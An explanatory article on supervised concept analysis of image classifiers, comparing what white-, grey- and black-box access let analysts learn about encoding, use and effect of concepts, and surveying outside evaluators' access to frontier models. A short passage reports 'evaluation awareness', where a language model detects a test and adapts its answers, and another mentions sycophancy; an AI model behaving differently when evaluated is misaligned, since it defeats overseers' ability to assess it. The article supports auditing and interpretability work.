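# White-box and black-box access in supervised concept analysis of neural networks

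## What supervised concept analysis is, and what access means

Supervised concept analysis is the study of how a trained neural network relates to a concept that a person has chosen in advance. A concept is a property that people can name and recognise in an input, such as a wheel in a street scene or a beard on a face. The field is part of explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to explain the behaviour and inner workings of learned systems in terms people understand. Most published methods for supervised concept analysis deal with networks that process images. Much of the demand comes from safety and fairness work. An engineer may want to check whether a pedestrian detector internally represents the concept "leg", and an auditor may want to know whether smiles affect a hiring tool's output.

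Heatmaps, an older tool, mark the pixels that mattered most for one decision but don't show how the network interpreted them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps of the same dog photograph, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Concept analysis starts from the property instead of the pixels.

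### A face classifier and the concept "beard"

One example is a network that receives a portrait and returns the probability that the person in it is male. During training, an algorithm adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its answers matched the labels "male" and "not male" on many example portraits. None of the labels were about beards, but the analyst wants to know how the trained network relates to the concept of a beard.

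Researchers often build classifiers of this kind because the public dataset CelebA makes it easy. It holds 202,599 portraits of 10,177 celebrities, each portrait labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "bald" or "mustache". In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) took three image networks with general training, trained them further on CelebA to predict two of the attributes ("male" and "attractive"), and used 26 of the others as concepts. So whether an attribute counts as a concept depends on the network and its task. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, focuses mainly on concepts that are not among the network's outputs.

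The network computes its answer in layers. For each portrait, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. In ResNet-18, one of the three networks in the CelebA experiment, the last list before the answer has 512 entries. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each portrait is a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space. If the bearded portraits fall mostly on one side of some flat boundary and the clean-shaven ones on the other, the activations carry information about beards, even if no single number stands for "beard".

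To look for such a boundary, the analyst needs concept labels, which record whether each portrait shows a beard. In the simplest format, each portrait x has a label a, equal to 1 for a beard and 0 for none. The analyst then trains a small concept model, often called a probe, to predict a from the portrait's activations z. The model is usually linear. It computes a score w·z + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and predicts "beard" when the score is positive. The weights w also give the direction in the latent space in which the score rises fastest, called the concept activation vector (CAV).

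Some methods need labels with more detail than yes or no, such as a mask that outlines the beard pixel by pixel, a continuous grade, or one of several values. Labels are also the main expense. Many of these methods use Broden, a collection of 63,305 images that covers 1,197 classes of object, part, material, texture, colour and scene. The rarest classes have as few as ten examples.

### Two neighbouring kinds of work

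In supervised concept analysis, a person names a concept and supplies labelled examples before anyone examines the network. In unsupervised analysis, an algorithm first searches the activations for recurring patterns, for instance by cutting images into patches and clustering the patches by their activations, and people then try to say what each cluster has in common. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, also distinguishes concepts "specified in advance" from concepts "discovered from activations"; it concentrates on discovery and leaves the supervised methods for a later version. An unsupervised search may return patterns that nobody has a word for. Supervised analysis avoids this problem, but it can only report on the concepts somebody thought to ask about, and Schwalbe lists it as an open problem that the analyst has no clear way of telling which ones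 are missing.

A second distinction is between analysing a finished network and building one around concepts from the start. Post hoc methods analyse a finished network, called the target network, without changing it. The best-known design built around concepts is the concept bottleneck model, in which each unit in one layer must predict a named concept and everything after that layer uses only those predictions. A face classifier of this type would have a "beard" unit that anyone could read or overwrite. The unit may also encode other information, a fault known as leakage, but the analyst still knows which unit is meant to represent the concept.

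Supervised concept analysis is done post hoc, which means that the analyst supplies a concept and uses it to study a network that someone else has already trained. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) uses "supervised" differently. It divides its field into supervised and unsupervised concept learning, which are two ways of training networks with concepts built in, such as concept bottleneck models. Those models are relevant here only when an analyst trains one to imitate a network whose internals the analyst cannot access.

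### What the analyst can reach

Suppose one cuts the network in two at the layer of interest. The first part, g, turns the portrait x into activations, z = g(x). The second part, h, turns activations into the answer. The whole network is then

f(x) = h(g(x)).

*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) calls the two parts the bottom and the top of the network. Access means which of these parts the analyst can run, and on what inputs.

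With black-box access, the analyst can only choose x and see f(x). With white-box access, the analyst can also run g and h separately, and so can read the activations, change them, and feed the changed version to h. The changed activations can include points of the latent space that no real portrait would produce. White-box access also includes the weights and the gradients. The gradient of h gives, for each activation, the rate at which the answer would change if that activation rose slightly. Grey-box access is anything in between. A typical example is an interface that returns an embedding (the activations of one late layer) along with the answer.

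| Access | f(x) for chosen inputs | Activations g(x) | h(z) for edited activations z | Weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | yes | no | no | no |
| Grey-box (interface with an embedding) | yes | one layer | no | no |
| White-box | yes | every layer | yes | yes |

The gradient column does not show a small difference between f and h. An analyst who can only query the model can still estimate how f responds to the pixels by repeatedly changing the portrait slightly, querying again, and comparing the two probabilities. Nothing similar works for h, because the analyst cannot access its input.

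Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define the three levels in nearly the same way for external audits of AI systems, and they add two other kinds of access. With "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any computation on the system but cannot copy its parameters. For concept analysis, this is as good as full white-box access. "Outside-the-box" access means access to documentation, training data and other facts about how the system was developed, which an analyst may have or lack at any of the three levels.

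Their scheme counts sampling probabilities as grey-box information. This makes sense for language models, whose users ordinarily see only text, but it fits image classifiers less well, because probabilities are normally their output. *OCCAM* (2026), which explains image classifiers by removing concepts from the picture, assumes "query-only access", with each query returning the scores for all classes. *UNBOX* (2026) is otherwise stricter, ruling out knowledge of the architecture, the training data and even the class definitions, but it also relies on output probabilities. A service that returned only the winning label would not give either method the information it needs, although it would still be called a black box.

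### Two meanings of "black box"

A worse confusion comes from the two meanings of "black box." Rudin defines a black-box model as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that is proprietary. The first definition concerns understanding and the second concerns access, and a model can meet either one without the other. A ResNet with public weights is a black box only in the first sense, because anyone can read the weights but reading them isn't enough to understand the model. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, has a secret formula. Rudin reports that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest about equally well. If a firm sold those three rules as a secret formula, the model would be a black box only in the second sense, because any judge who saw the rules could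 understand them.

Much of the literature on concepts uses the first meaning. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, make black boxes "intervenable" by training a probe on the activations of a middle layer and then editing those activations. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, extract visual patterns from a hidden layer of their "black-box classifier" and then retrain its weights, which requires nearly full access to the model. In *Concept frustration* (2026), the "black-box model" is a predictor that takes another network's activations as its input. None of these methods would work on a system available only through a query interface.

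By contrast, Tokas and colleagues define a black-box model as one whose weights are not accessible, and *OCCAM* and *UNBOX* use the term in the same sense. Schwalbe's review uses both meanings. Its abstract refers to deep networks as black boxes to be opened, and a later passage on methods uses "black-box function" for a network whose internals the analyst cannot access.

"White box" also has two meanings. Xiong and colleagues classify networks as black, grey or white box by how transparent their decisions are, and a person can completely trace the reasoning of a white-box model. The public ResNet is a black box under that scheme, but an auditor who holds it has white-box access under the scheme of Casper and colleagues.

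Titles and abstracts are therefore a poor guide for choosing a method, and the method section is a better one. If it splits the network into two functions, mentions a layer, or takes a derivative with respect to anything but the input, the method needs access to some of the network's internals. Papers use different letters for the two functions. Xiong and colleagues write h(g(x)), as above, while Laguna and colleagues write g(h(x)), where h produces the activations.

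### Schwalbe's definition and the problem of the substitute

Schwalbe defines concept analysis as any activity that tries to associate concepts with "vectors or sub-spaces in one preselected latent space" of a deep network. She requires the concept model that links them to be simple, which in practice mostly means linear, so that the explanation does not itself need explaining. The model must also be global. For example, a single vector for "beard" should apply to all portraits, unlike a heatmap, which applies to only one. She wants the analysis to show whether the latent space represents the concept, how well, how, and with which properties.

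Given that definition, a reliance on white-box access is unsurprising. Schwalbe's table of supervised post-hoc methods has thirteen entries. She writes that all the supervised methods before the last one "assume full white-box access", and that Haselhoff and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2021 by training a second network, a concept bottleneck model, to imitate the network being analysed.

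"Full" is a little too strong. Network Dissection, the earliest method in her table, compares the activations of single units with masks that outline the concept, so the analyst only has to read g(x), and an interface that returned those activations would be enough. Other methods need more. TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how the output changes along a CAV, so it also requires the gradient of h. But the remark is right on the most important point, since all of the methods need something from inside the network and none could work from f(x) alone.

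The exception does not fit the definition well. The second network, the student model, has its own layers, which in the 2021 work come from a ResNet50 that need not resemble the target network. Any vector for "beard" that the analyst finds in those layers belongs to the student's latent space, and the target network contributes only its outputs. By Schwalbe's wording, the method therefore performs a concept analysis of the student rather than the target.

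One might hope that a good enough imitation closes the gap. It does not, and the reason is elementary. Take any invertible map φ from the latent space to itself, and build a new network whose first part is φ applied after g and whose second part undoes φ before applying h. On every input,

h(φ⁻¹(φ(g(x)))) = h(g(x)),

so the two networks agree perfectly. Their latent spaces can differ a great deal. If φ bends the space enough, a flat boundary that separated beards from bare chins in the first network becomes a crumpled surface in the second, and a linear concept model that succeeded on one will fail on the other. Fidelity, the degree to which a student's outputs match the target's, cannot tell the two apart.

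Rudin also points out that one model can reproduce another's predictions using different features. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history and don't explicitly use race. Because race correlates with both in the available data, a second model could reproduce their predictions fairly accurately with a rule about race, but that rule would not describe how the original models work. Similarly, a student model with a "beard" unit may closely match the face classifier's answers even if the classifier uses the jaw or the hairline.

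Later black-box methods don't use a student, but they fit the definition no better. *OCCAM* compares the classifier's scores before and after removing a concept from the image, but never links the concept to the classifier's latent space. *Hide and Seek* uses a concept vector, but the vector lies in the latent space of SigLIP, a separate image-text model that helps find the concept in the image.

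*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), an overview that Schwalbe co-wrote, still ties concepts to representations in a model's latent spaces. So does the account of "concept detection" in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026). Tokas and colleagues instead ask how much a concept contributed to a prediction, a question that doesn't refer to a latent space. The broad description of the field, as the study of how a trained network relates to a chosen concept, covers both approaches. It also lets two analysts report on "beard" in the same face classifier when one has measured something about g and the other something about f.

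## Deciding which question the available access can answer

Suppose one analyst trains a concept model on the face classifier's activations and finds that the model detects beards in 95 of 100 new portraits. Another retouches the beards out of the same portraits and finds that the classifier's probability of "male" barely changes. These results are compatible because the first analyst tested whether beards can be detected from the activations, while the second tested whether removing them changes the output. An analyst has to choose the question first and then check whether the available access is enough to answer it.

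### Encoding, use and effect

Encoding concerns whether the activations carry the concept. To test this, the analyst trains a concept model on z = g(x) and evaluates it on portraits not used in training. Schwalbe treats the concept model's performance as a proxy for how well the layer represents the concept. The result depends on the kind of concept model, because a linear one misses information that only a curved boundary would pick out. In most of this literature, "encoded" therefore means "readable by a linear model".

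The network uses that internal representation if its answer depends on it. To test this, the analyst changes the activations for a bearded portrait from z to z′, so that they resemble those for a clean-shaven one, and compares h(z′) with h(z).

To measure the beard's effect on the output, the analyst makes a second version x′ of the portrait, identical except that the beard is removed, and compares f(x′) with f(x).

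The three are only loosely linked. Since f(x) = h(g(x)), f(x′) can differ from f(x) only if g(x′) differs from g(x). A proven effect therefore shows that the layer responds to the beard somehow, though perhaps not in a way that a linear concept model could detect. But the layer can respond to the beard without any effect on the output, because h may not depend on everything in g(x). Use doesn't guarantee an effect either. The direction that a concept model finds for "beard" may also encode the shape of the jaw, so editing the activations along it can change the output even if shaving the man in the picture would not.

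### What each level of access adds

Access comes in finer steps than black, grey and white. In this table, each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the analyst can get | Encoding | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | no | no | only where the label flips |
| Output scores | no | no | yes |
| A returned embedding | at one layer | only in special cases | yes |
| Activations | at every layer | only in special cases | yes |
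| Gradients | at every layer | for small changes | yes |
| Editable activations | at every layer | yes | yes |

The last column assumes that the analyst can produce a convincing portrait without the beard. This is an image-editing problem, and access to the classifier does little to solve it.

An analyst who sees only labels can miss large changes in a classifier's output. Suppose the classifier gives a bearded man a probability of 0.97 for "male" and gives the retouched portrait 0.62. The label is "male" both times, so the analyst would record no change. With many portraits, the analyst can count how often the label flips, but a concept that moves most scores without carrying them across 0.5 will still appear to have little effect. Scores reveal these shifts, but differences in probability can understate changes near 0 and 1. A drop from 0.9999 to 0.999 looks negligible, yet the log-odds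 (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p) fall from 9.2 to 6.9, as large a shift as a drop from 0.97 to about 0.76. Log-odds are therefore better for comparing near-certain predictions.

When a service returns an embedding, the analyst can investigate the encoding question for that layer. Sometimes the embedding also reveals more than the provider intended. In ResNet-18, a single linear layer follows the last 512 activations, z, so for a yes-or-no answer the log-odds equal w·z + b. Each query that returns both the embedding and the score gives the analyst one equation in 513 unknowns. With 513 portraits whose embeddings are not redundant, the analyst can solve for w and b, then compute h for any edited embedding without querying the service again. This works only if the service returns the true input of the last layer and doesn't round or rescale the numbers. Providers worry about this kind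 of reconstruction. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of the access that AI companies could give to outside evaluators, warns that log-probabilities can reveal the size of a model's hidden layers.

With access to every layer's activations, an analyst can find where in the network the concept first becomes readable. This usually doesn't settle whether the network uses the concept, because reading the activations doesn't show what later layers do with them. Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues both classify reading inner activations as grey-box access, and Charnock and colleagues define white-box access as also allowing an evaluator to change them. The distinction between reading and changing activations is a sensible one for concept analysis.

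With gradients, the analyst can compute how fast the answer changes as the activations move along the CAV, but only for small steps. If h is flat at a portrait's own activations and steep a little farther out, the gradient is near zero even though a larger change would flip the answer. An analyst who can edit the activations can test larger changes by deleting the concept entirely or inserting the activations of another portrait. If gradients are unavailable, the analyst can also estimate the rate of change by editing the activations in small steps along the CAV and measuring the difference in the answer.

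### Two networks that no query can separate

An example shows why output scores can't establish whether a network encodes a concept, however many queries the analyst makes. Let x1 and x2 be independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. For instance, x1 could represent a square jaw and x2 a beard, in a population where the two are unrelated.

Network A has hidden units (x1, x2) with output weights 1 and 0, so its output is x1. Network B has hidden units (x1, x1) with output weights ½ and ½, so its output is ½x1 + ½x1 = x1. An analyst could try all four possible inputs and still not know from the outputs alone which network was being tested.

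Now take x2 as the concept. On network A, a concept model with the weights (0, 1) is right every time. Network B's hidden layer doesn't encode x2. It depends only on x1, which is independent of x2, so no concept model can do better than chance. Flipping x2 in the input changes neither network's output. In network A, the analyst can also set the second hidden unit to any value without changing the output, because that unit's output weight is 0, so network A encodes x2 without using it.

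The two networks also differ on x1, though both encode and use it. If the analyst changes the first hidden unit from −1 to +1, network A's output rises by 2 and network B's by only 1, because B's other unit still holds the old value. An analyst who edited single units would report that x1 matters half as much in B, though a user would notice no difference between the networks. So a measurement of how much a network uses a concept depends on how the network spreads that concept over its units.

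All of this assumes that the inputs are independent. Suppose x2 equals x1 in 90 percent of cases, much as beards go with other male features in real portraits. A concept model on network B could then predict x2 with 90 percent accuracy from x1 alone, although no connection leads from x2 into the network. A black-box comparison of average outputs would also wrongly suggest that x2 affects the output. The average would be 0.8 for inputs with x2 = +1 and −0.8 for inputs with x2 = −1, but flipping x2 in any single input would not change the output. To measure a concept's effect, the analyst has to change the concept within one input rather than compare inputs with and without it.

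Larger networks have the same freedom. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyze it exactly for two-layer linear networks and use simulations for nonlinear ones. Two of their changes to nonlinear networks produce A and B from a network with one hidden unit that passes x1 on. Adding a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero gives A, and duplicating the existing unit while halving the outgoing weights gives B. Neither change alters the output for any input.

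In a more vivid example, they trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on images of handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images, laid out together, formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. In another simulation, they trained a linear decoder on the hidden layer of a linear network and let the weights drift among solutions that computed the same outputs. The decoder's accuracy soon deteriorated. By the same reasoning, an analyst should not rely on a CAV found for one version of a classifier when studying the next, even if both versions give identical answers.

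A reasonable objection is that networks are not trained to produce contrived representations such as the elephant. Braun and colleagues address this by showing that if a linear network solves its task with the smallest possible weights, its hidden representation is fixed up to rotation and reflection and omits inputs that don't matter for the task. In the example, the squared weights add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 in network A and to 1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 2.5 in network B. The smallest total that still yields the output x1 is 2, and every network that reaches it ignores x2. Training methods that penalise large weights push networks towards small-weight solutions like these. If an analyst knew that the target network was close to such a minimum, they could infer that a concept with no effect on the output was probably not encoded.

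But the analyst would have to know that from some other source. Neither good accuracy on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs would show it, because a network can have both with nearly arbitrary hidden layers. Robustness to noise in the weights does narrow the possibilities, but an outsider can't test for it when the provider keeps the weights secret. The proof also covers only two-layer linear networks. A face classifier that began as a general image network may well retain features from its earlier training that its current task doesn't need.

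Braun and colleagues rearranged their networks on purpose, whereas *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that came out of ordinary searches. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture, here a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred such networks over many generations by picking the images they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the second, which has the same architecture, from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's colours.

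The two networks produce skull images that look identical, but their internals are very different. The skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the bred network and persists, while in the trained network it doesn't appear until the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network widens the mouth or closes an eye, whereas in the trained network it distorts the whole picture. The trained network is in effect a student model with nearly perfect fidelity. The output comparison already covers the whole picture, so more queries of that kind would not have exposed the difference.

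The disorder in the trained network remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at the activations along their principal components and when they moved the weights in random directions. This suggests that the network does not simply hold the same features in rotated coordinates, where a linear concept model could still find them because it can pick out any direction. The experiment shows how far two networks with the same outputs can diverge internally without anyone arranging it. However, it offers little guidance on how often ordinary image classifiers diverge that much, because the researchers examined only three pictures in detail and breeding by human taste is an unusual way to obtain a network.

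### Published methods by access and question

The next table includes some methods not yet introduced. Net2Vec extends Network Dissection from single units to weighted combinations of units. CLIP-Dissect labels units with words using CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Regression Concept Vectors handle concepts that come in degrees. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) looks for a set of units that guarantees a given prediction and from which no unit can be dropped without losing the guarantee. It counts every unit as a concept, whether or not anyone has a word for it, so the table includes it for contrast.

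| Method | Access needed | Question answered | Form of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | activations | encoding, unit by unit | masks that outline the concept |
| Net2Vec | activations | encoding, in combinations of units | masks |
| CLIP-Dissect | activations | encoding, unit by unit | words and unlabelled images |
| Regression Concept Vectors | activations, and gradients for a sensitivity score | encoding and use | continuous grades |
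| TCAV | activations and gradients | use, for small changes | yes-or-no labels |
| Probe and edit (Laguna and colleagues) | editable activations | use | yes-or-no labels |
| OPTIMUS | activations, last-layer weights, gradients | use, for one prediction | none |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model, original form | embedding | encoding, and whether the concepts suffice for the task | yes-or-no labels or concept names |
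| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model as a student | outputs | none directly | yes-or-no labels or concept names |
| Concept bottleneck student (Haselhoff and colleagues) | outputs | none directly | concept labels |
| Hide and Seek | output scores | effect | concept names and unlabelled images |
| UNBOX | output scores | effect, for descriptions it generates itself | none |

The available access largely determines which question a method can answer. Methods that only read the network's internals can show whether it encodes a concept, and methods that differentiate or edit them can show whether it uses the concept. Methods that query the network can show what effect the concept has on its output, unless they use a student model as an intermediary. With either white-box or black-box access, an analyst who has no labelled images can work from concept names, because image-text models such as CLIP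 can stand in for the labels.

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2023, take up two rows. The original form projects the target network's embedding onto each concept's CAV and trains a new linear predictor on the projections. This shows which concepts the embedding carries and whether they are enough for the task. Because the new predictor replaces h, its weights are not evidence of what h did.

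An analyst who can't access the target's embedding can take one from another network and train the predictor to reproduce the target's answers. The resulting model is a student of the target and doesn't provide information about the target's activations. Tokas and colleagues present the method only in this form. They built it on ResNet-18 and on SigLIP, and used both to explain targets with other architectures. They state in their introduction that the method requires a labelled concept dataset, but in their comparison table that it doesn't. Both are possible, since the CAVs can come from labelled images or from CLIP's encoding of the concept names. To interpret a result, a reader has to know whose embedding the analyst used, which the method's name doesn't specify.

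Summaries of other people's methods need the same care. *UNBOX* states that LIME and SHAP, two older tools that explain a prediction by identifying the inputs that influenced it, can't operate in a black-box setting. Hoarau and colleagues call the same tools purely model-agnostic, which is right at least for the basic versions, since these alter the input and record the output. Tokas and colleagues write that TCAV requires access to the model's weights, but it requires activations and gradients, which a provider could return without releasing the weights.

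An analyst can also combine white-box and black-box access. Casper and colleagues report that many attacks on closed models begin as white-box attacks on open ones, which the attacker then tries on the closed target. An analyst could similarly examine a public face classifier from the inside, find that it uses beards, and then query a closed classifier to test whether beards affect its output. The finding from the public classifier is only a hypothesis about the closed one, and the queries can confirm only that beards have an effect.

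### The case for white-box access

Schwalbe argues from safety assessment, where an engineer who has to approve a pedestrian detector wants to know whether it respects rules such as "eyes usually belong to a movable object". Inspecting individual decisions isn't enough to check this, because the rule applies to all images and nobody can fully specify what an image of a pedestrian looks like. If the engineer can find "eye" and "person" in the latent space, they can check how the network relates them in general, and perhaps repair the representation if the relation is wrong. Schwalbe notes that under the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, manual inspection of algorithms is already an important safety measure.

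This argument is persuasive for debugging, where the engineer wants to change the network anyway. For safety, the engineer also has to show that the network uses the concept, because a layer can represent a concept that never influences the output, as in Network A.

Casper and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about untested inputs. Black-box access also hides the parts of a system. A commercial service may put filters before and after the network, in which case f(x) describes the network and filters together. Developers who know the tests can adjust the answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning.

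Their best example concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers differently depending on whether a user claims to be conservative or liberal. By querying the model, the auditor can only collect conversations in which nothing seems to go wrong. If no classifier could tell from the activations which the user claimed to be, the auditor would have stronger evidence, because the later layers, h, can't respond to a difference that the earlier layers, g, don't pass on.

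The logic is sound, but its conditions are hard to meet. Every kind of classifier would have to fail, but analysts mostly train linear ones and test them on only a sample of conversations. A language model has to process what users write, so the information will usually be somewhere in its activations. The test will then be positive, which doesn't show whether the model uses the information. White-box access therefore gives the strongest evidence when the concept is missing from the activations. Queries give the strongest evidence when the output changes, because one clear change proves an effect, while even a thousand unchanged outputs don't rule one out.

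Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, points to another difficulty with language models, "evaluation awareness", which is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and adapt its answers. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, its outputs are poor evidence, and Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. The problem hardly affects a face classifier, which handles each portrait separately, but it gives analysts who study concepts such as honesty in a language model a serious reason to examine the model's internals.

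### The case for black-box access

A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool cares whether the score would have been different without the smile, which is a question about effect, not about the tool's hidden layers. White-box findings can even mislead here. If x2 were a protected attribute, an auditor examining network A would find it perfectly readable and might raise the alarm, although the output can't depend on it.

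*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses evidence in AI auditing, calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any kind of model, and lets the auditor try new inputs instead of relying on old records. The paper adds that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". This is true for the inputs the auditor sends, provided the deployed system is the one tested and doesn't treat tests differently. In concept analysis, the inputs are often artificial. If the analyst hides a beard behind a black rectangle, the result shows how the classifier handles faces with black rectangles, which may differ from how it handles clean-shaven faces.

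Black-box methods also carry over between architectures, and the analyst never has to choose a layer. Tokas and colleagues applied Hide and Seek to a convolutional ResNet, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, and then to models that write image captions or outline crop fields, for which TCAV and concept bottleneck models have no ready-made version. White-box methods often place requirements on the model. OPTIMUS, for example, needs a linear final layer, and its guarantee holds only if the activations before that layer are bounded, and the popular ReLU activation is not. When the provider updates the classifier, a black-box analyst can resubmit the same portraits and their retouched versions, but an analyst using CAVs has to train new concept models.

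None of this makes black-box access sufficient, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* doesn't claim that it does. But it is often the only access available. *UNBOX* observes that companies increasingly offer vision models only as services that return probabilities.

### What outside evaluators could reach in 2025 and 2026

Access to commercial models is best documented for large language models, whose developers invite outside organisations to test them for dangerous capabilities. These tests are not designed for concept analysis, but they show how much of a closed model a trusted outsider can access.

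In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written chain of thought. The chain of thought is text and contains no activations, so it doesn't help answer the encoding question. Evaluators also had little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

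That code asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels and suggest how they fit the code's wording:

| Proposed level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Matching phrase in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | black-box | minimal | "best practice" |
| AL2 | grey-box | substantial | "the state of the art" |
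| AL3 | white-box | comprehensive | "more innovative" processes |

The matching is their own interpretation. If it is right, a company can meet the lowest standard while its evaluators can study only effects. Evaluators could begin to read activations at AL2 and edit them at AL3. Some options at the lower levels are still useful for concept analysis. For example, at AL1 a company may let evaluators switch off the safety filters around a model so that they can measure effects on the model alone.

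Companies cite the risk of leaks as a reason to withhold access, and some proposals aim to reduce that risk. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors de facto white-box access through an interface. In one version, the auditor develops the analysis on a mock model and then submits the code to run on the real one. That would suit concept models well, since training one needs only the activations for a set of labelled inputs. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, has worked with experts on an "Access–Risk Matrix" that charts the risks of different types of access to closed frontier models.

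On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, this access is roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the last restriction more narrowly, as redactions of "certain model architecture details". METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

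This access doesn't fit easily into the levels above. Anthropic compares it to the access of a team of employees, who might work with activations or only with transcripts. The restriction on architecture could matter, because an analyst who trains a concept model has to know at least which layer the activations come from. The arrangement is also voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate.

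METR has said that its report will describe the scope and limits of its access. Casper and colleagues want every audit to do this, because readers can't interpret the results otherwise. A finding about a single concept needs the same description, because "Beards have no influence on this classifier" could mean that the label never flipped, that the scores changed by at most a few hundredths, or that edits to one layer left the answer unchanged.

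## Finding a concept in the activations with white-box access

An analyst who can read a layer's activations can test directly whether the layer encodes a concept, which they can't determine from output scores alone. In nearly every method, the analyst collects examples with and without the concept, chooses a layer, records its activations for each example, trains a concept model on some of the examples, and tests it on the others. The methods differ mainly in the concept model.

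### Examples, layer and activations

For "beard", the positive examples are portraits of bearded people. The negative examples can be random images, or portraits that someone has confirmed show no beard. Small sets are common. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TCAV, used 30 images per concept from a search engine in some of its experiments.

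Ideally, the positive and negative examples differ only in the concept. If all the positive examples are men and half the negative ones are women, a concept model can score well by telling men from women. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, notes more generally that examples show which things fall under a concept but leave its meaning open. A set of bearded portraits, for example, could also illustrate the concept of a face with a dark lower half.

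The choice of layer depends on the concept. Räz reports that in experiments by Kim and colleagues, concept models for colours and shapes were already accurate in early layers, while those for complex concepts such as gender did better in later ones. An analyst with no reason to prefer one layer should test several.

Most image networks are convolutional, meaning that their layers consist of filters, small pattern detectors that the network slides across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called an activation map. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, 512 filters each produce a 7 × 7 map, so one portrait yields 25,088 numbers. The analyst can keep them all, as TCAV does, or save memory by averaging each map, which leaves 512 numbers. A third option is to treat every grid position as a separate example, so that the concept model also shows where the concept is in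 the picture.

Testing on held-out portraits is essential because, in spaces this large, accuracy on the training examples is almost no evidence that a linear model has learned the concept. A linear model with d weights and a constant can separate d + 1 points however they are labeled, unless the points lie in some special arrangement. With 512 activations, it can therefore fit 513 portraits perfectly even if the "bearded" labels were assigned at random.

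### Matching single filters to masks

The simplest concept model is a single filter. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the places where a filter responds strongly with masks that people had drawn around each concept. For filter k, they collected the activations at every position in every Broden image and found the threshold T_k that only the top 0.5 percent exceed:

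P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.

They then enlarged the filter's activation map to the size of the image and marked the pixels at or above the threshold. If M_k(x) is the marked area in image x and L_c(x) is the mask for concept c, the score is the intersection over union,

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

where both sums run over the images that have labels for c's category, such as "part" or "colour". Suppose a filter marks 3,000 pixels, the beard masks cover 2,000, and 1,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 4,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.25.

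Bau and colleagues called a filter a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is low for two areas of equal size, which reach it when less than 8 percent of each overlaps. It is stricter when the filter marks a much smaller area than the concept covers. A filter that marks only 0.5 percent of the pixels can't score above 0.1 on a concept that covers 5 percent, even if every pixel it marks is correct. IoU is therefore more useful for comparing filters and networks than for measuring how well a filter detects a concept.

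Human raters accepted 71 percent of the method's labels for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network trained here to recognise scenes, and 37 percent for the first. They accepted 91 and 82 percent of the labels written by people for the same two layers. The method labelled one filter with the texture "chequered" where human annotators had written "windows". Räz sees a deeper problem in the fixed list of concepts, because the best match on a limited list may not be the right one.

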